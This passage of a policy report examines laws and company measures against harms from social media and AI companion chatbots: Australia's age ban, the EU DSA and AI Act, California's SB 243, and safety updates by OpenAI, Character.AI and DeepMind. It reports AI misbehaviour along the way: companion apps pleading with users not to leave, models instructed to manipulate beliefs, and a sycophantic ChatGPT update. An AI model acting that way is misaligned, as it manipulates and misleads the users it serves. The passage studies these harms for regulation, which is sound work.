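A study in the *BMJ*, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 over a similar period. More than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. Daily use stayed about the same at ages 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). The older teenagers make a useful comparison because the limit doesn't apply to them. If use was rising among all teenagers, the law may have held it back a little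 among the younger ones. But use also tends to rise with age, and the sample was small.

Children may also have moved to other services. eSafety found that they used messaging apps and online games more often than before, but their use of AI chatbots did not change significantly (Holt, 2026, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*).

A year after Australia's ban on social media for under-16s took effect, there was little sign of improvement. Hannah Jarman, a researcher at Deakin University, surveyed 12- to 17-year-olds during the first eight months, and more than nine in ten reported no change in their use. Her sample includes 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the law doesn't cover, so the survey somewhat understates the law's effect. In December 2026 eSafety fined TikTok A$364,000 for allegedly withholding documents, the first penalty under the new rules. The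 maximum penalty for failing to keep children off a platform is now A$109.2 million, according to AAP's *‘I went from 15 to 53’* (2026). Clemmie, 15, told AAP that she had got back into Instagram by scanning her mother's identity card.

Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Turkey have moved towards laws like Australia's without waiting for the results. Part of the case for Australia's law concerned harms other than low mood, such as grooming. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, cites a government-commissioned study of 10- to 15-year-olds in which about 14 per cent had experienced grooming behaviour. A law that reduced grooming would be worth having even if average wellbeing didn't change, so an evaluation should count such incidents as well as compare questionnaire scores.

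### Duties on design

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Pałka and Ilczuk argue that these duties cover individuals' mental wellbeing, mental health as part of public health, and the fundamental right to mental integrity. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

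The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, has used it against addictive design. In April 2024 it opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that gave people points for watching videos, and by August TikTok had made a binding promise to withdraw the rewards scheme from the EU. In May 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against Meta, partly over whether Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in children. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's main app broke the law through endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender system. It also thought TikTok's screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss. TikTok rejected the finding, which is not a final decision, and can still reply or offer changes.

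A regulator using the DSA can act without identifying a victim if a company has failed to assess a foreseeable risk or take reasonable steps against it. This suits effects that are small on average, but it also means that we learn little about harm from a successful case. TikTok, for example, gave up its rewards scheme before anyone had shown that it made people unwell.

Australia is adding a similar duty. From November 2027, a law passed at the end of 2026 will require online services to protect children from material that glorifies eating disorders, among other things, and to let users switch off algorithmic feeds. Clemmie and a friend told AAP they would probably leave those feeds on.

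### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

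To show that a system used a banned technique unlawfully, a regulator must establish that the technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, that they made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that this decision caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. The regulator need not show that the system's objective was to change people's behaviour, only that it had that effect, which avoids some of the difficulty of proving intent.

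A regulator could struggle to prove that companion apps cause significant harm by pleading with users not to leave. De Freitas and colleagues proved by experiment that the pleading keeps users chatting for longer, but an extra minute and a half of chatting is not significant harm. The regulator would have to show that repeated pleading adds up to something serious, such as lost sleep or emotional dependence, and no experiment has followed users for long enough to show that.

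The second link is hard to prove for any one person. In Akbulut and colleagues' conversations about food supplements, telling the model to manipulate people raised the share who changed sides from 41 to 55 per cent. The instruction seems to account for about 14 of every 55 changes, but nobody can tell which 14. The words "reasonably likely" should help, because under them a regulator can rely on a difference between groups. There would still be no significant harm, because the supplements were imaginary.

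### Laws for companion chatbots

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship. Their operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for dealing with talk of suicide that includes referring users to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a child, the chatbot must suggest a break and repeat that it isn't human at least every three hours. People injured because an operator broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

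New York has required chatbots to give users of all ages a similar reminder since November 2025. Such reminders are a weak safeguard. At one every three hours, Allan Brooks would have seen about 100 during his conversation with ChatGPT, but he could have known he was talking to software and still not realised that the mathematics was wrong.

An early draft of the California bill would have stopped companion chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged. The legislature removed that provision, so the final law deals mainly with crises and disclosure and does not restrict engagement optimisation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it and, on the same day, vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. He said the stricter bill might amount to a complete ban for minors.

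From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they have made. The numbers will be hard to interpret because an operator's count could rise if more of its users were in crisis, if it attracted more users or if its detector became more sensitive. The counts also won't measure whether the referrals helped.

The US Federal Trade Commission is collecting information too. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test AI companions for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. It issued the orders under a power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders could reveal internal evidence that outside researchers can't get, but they don't change any product.

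### What developers have done themselves

OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. The next month it began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason for longer before replying. In October it published results for an updated version of GPT-5 in the same post that estimated how many users were in crisis.

| Subject | Undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Acceptable replies on OpenAI's automated test, before and after the update |
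|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% fewer | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 42% fewer | 50% → 97% |

The tests used deliberately difficult conversations, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. The clinicians compared the update with an older model than the automated test did, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. If developers had tuned the model to pass the automated test, we would also expect large gains on it. OpenAI said it would make emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests for future models, which would fill one of the gaps that let it release the sycophantic update in April 2025.

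All these results describe what ChatGPT writes. They don't show whether anyone slept better, called a helpline or saw a friend. A study of users could find that replies the clinicians liked made people close the app and look for a more agreeable chatbot.

In November 2025, Character.AI went further and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Like Australia's law, the ban depends on the company knowing how old its users are.

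Google DeepMind has set a threshold for manipulation in its safety framework, which lists the model abilities that would call for extra precautions. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, calls it exploratory. The company tests models against the threshold using the methods from Akbulut and colleagues' nine studies, and has released the materials so that others can repeat the studies.

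This is a sensible way to watch for a political campaign or a fraudster using an unusually persuasive model. It would probably miss a companion chatbot that flatters its users, because the threshold concerns deliberate misuse and severe harm. King says DeepMind is exploring how to ethically test persuasion on deeply held beliefs, and will look next at audio, video and models that act on a user's behalf.

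### Speech, privacy and isolated users

The main legal objection in the United States is that these remedies restrict free expression. Jackson reports that some observers think the states got Meta to accept terms that courts would have struck down as unconstitutional in a law. A two-hour limit, for instance, cuts a teenager off from political news as well as beauty videos. Supporters reply that the rules target the product's design, not what anyone says, but feeds are hard to classify as either design or speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as protected expression, but it expressly left open whether this covers feeds that respond only to how users behave, which is close to how ranking by engagement works.

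Age checks affect adults too, because a company can't find the children without examining everyone. Suppose a platform has 100 million adult users and 10 million teenagers, and its software recognises 90 per cent of the teenagers but mistakes 5 per cent of the adults for teenagers. It would miss 1 million teenagers and restrict 5 million adults, who would have to prove their age to regain full access. Meta's settlement forbids it to demand government identity documents as proof of age, which protects privacy but leaves the company relying on the kind of estimates that Australian children have been getting past.

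Detecting distress is more intrusive, since a company has to analyse private conversations to do it. People who know that a program scans their messages for signs of suicide risk may also stop mentioning suicidal thoughts. The AI Act bans software that infers emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but no such ban applies to companion apps used at home, where people reveal far more.

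Restrictions can also take away something that helps. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that many adolescents see social media as critical to their social lives. In eSafety's survey, a small proportion of children said the age limit had made it harder to communicate or left them feeling less connected. Others reported better relationships and less pressure to be online. Surveys of about a thousand people will include few of those with the most to lose, such as teenagers whose only close friends live in another city. A limit that only a parent can lift is hardest on teenagers whose parents contribute to their distress.
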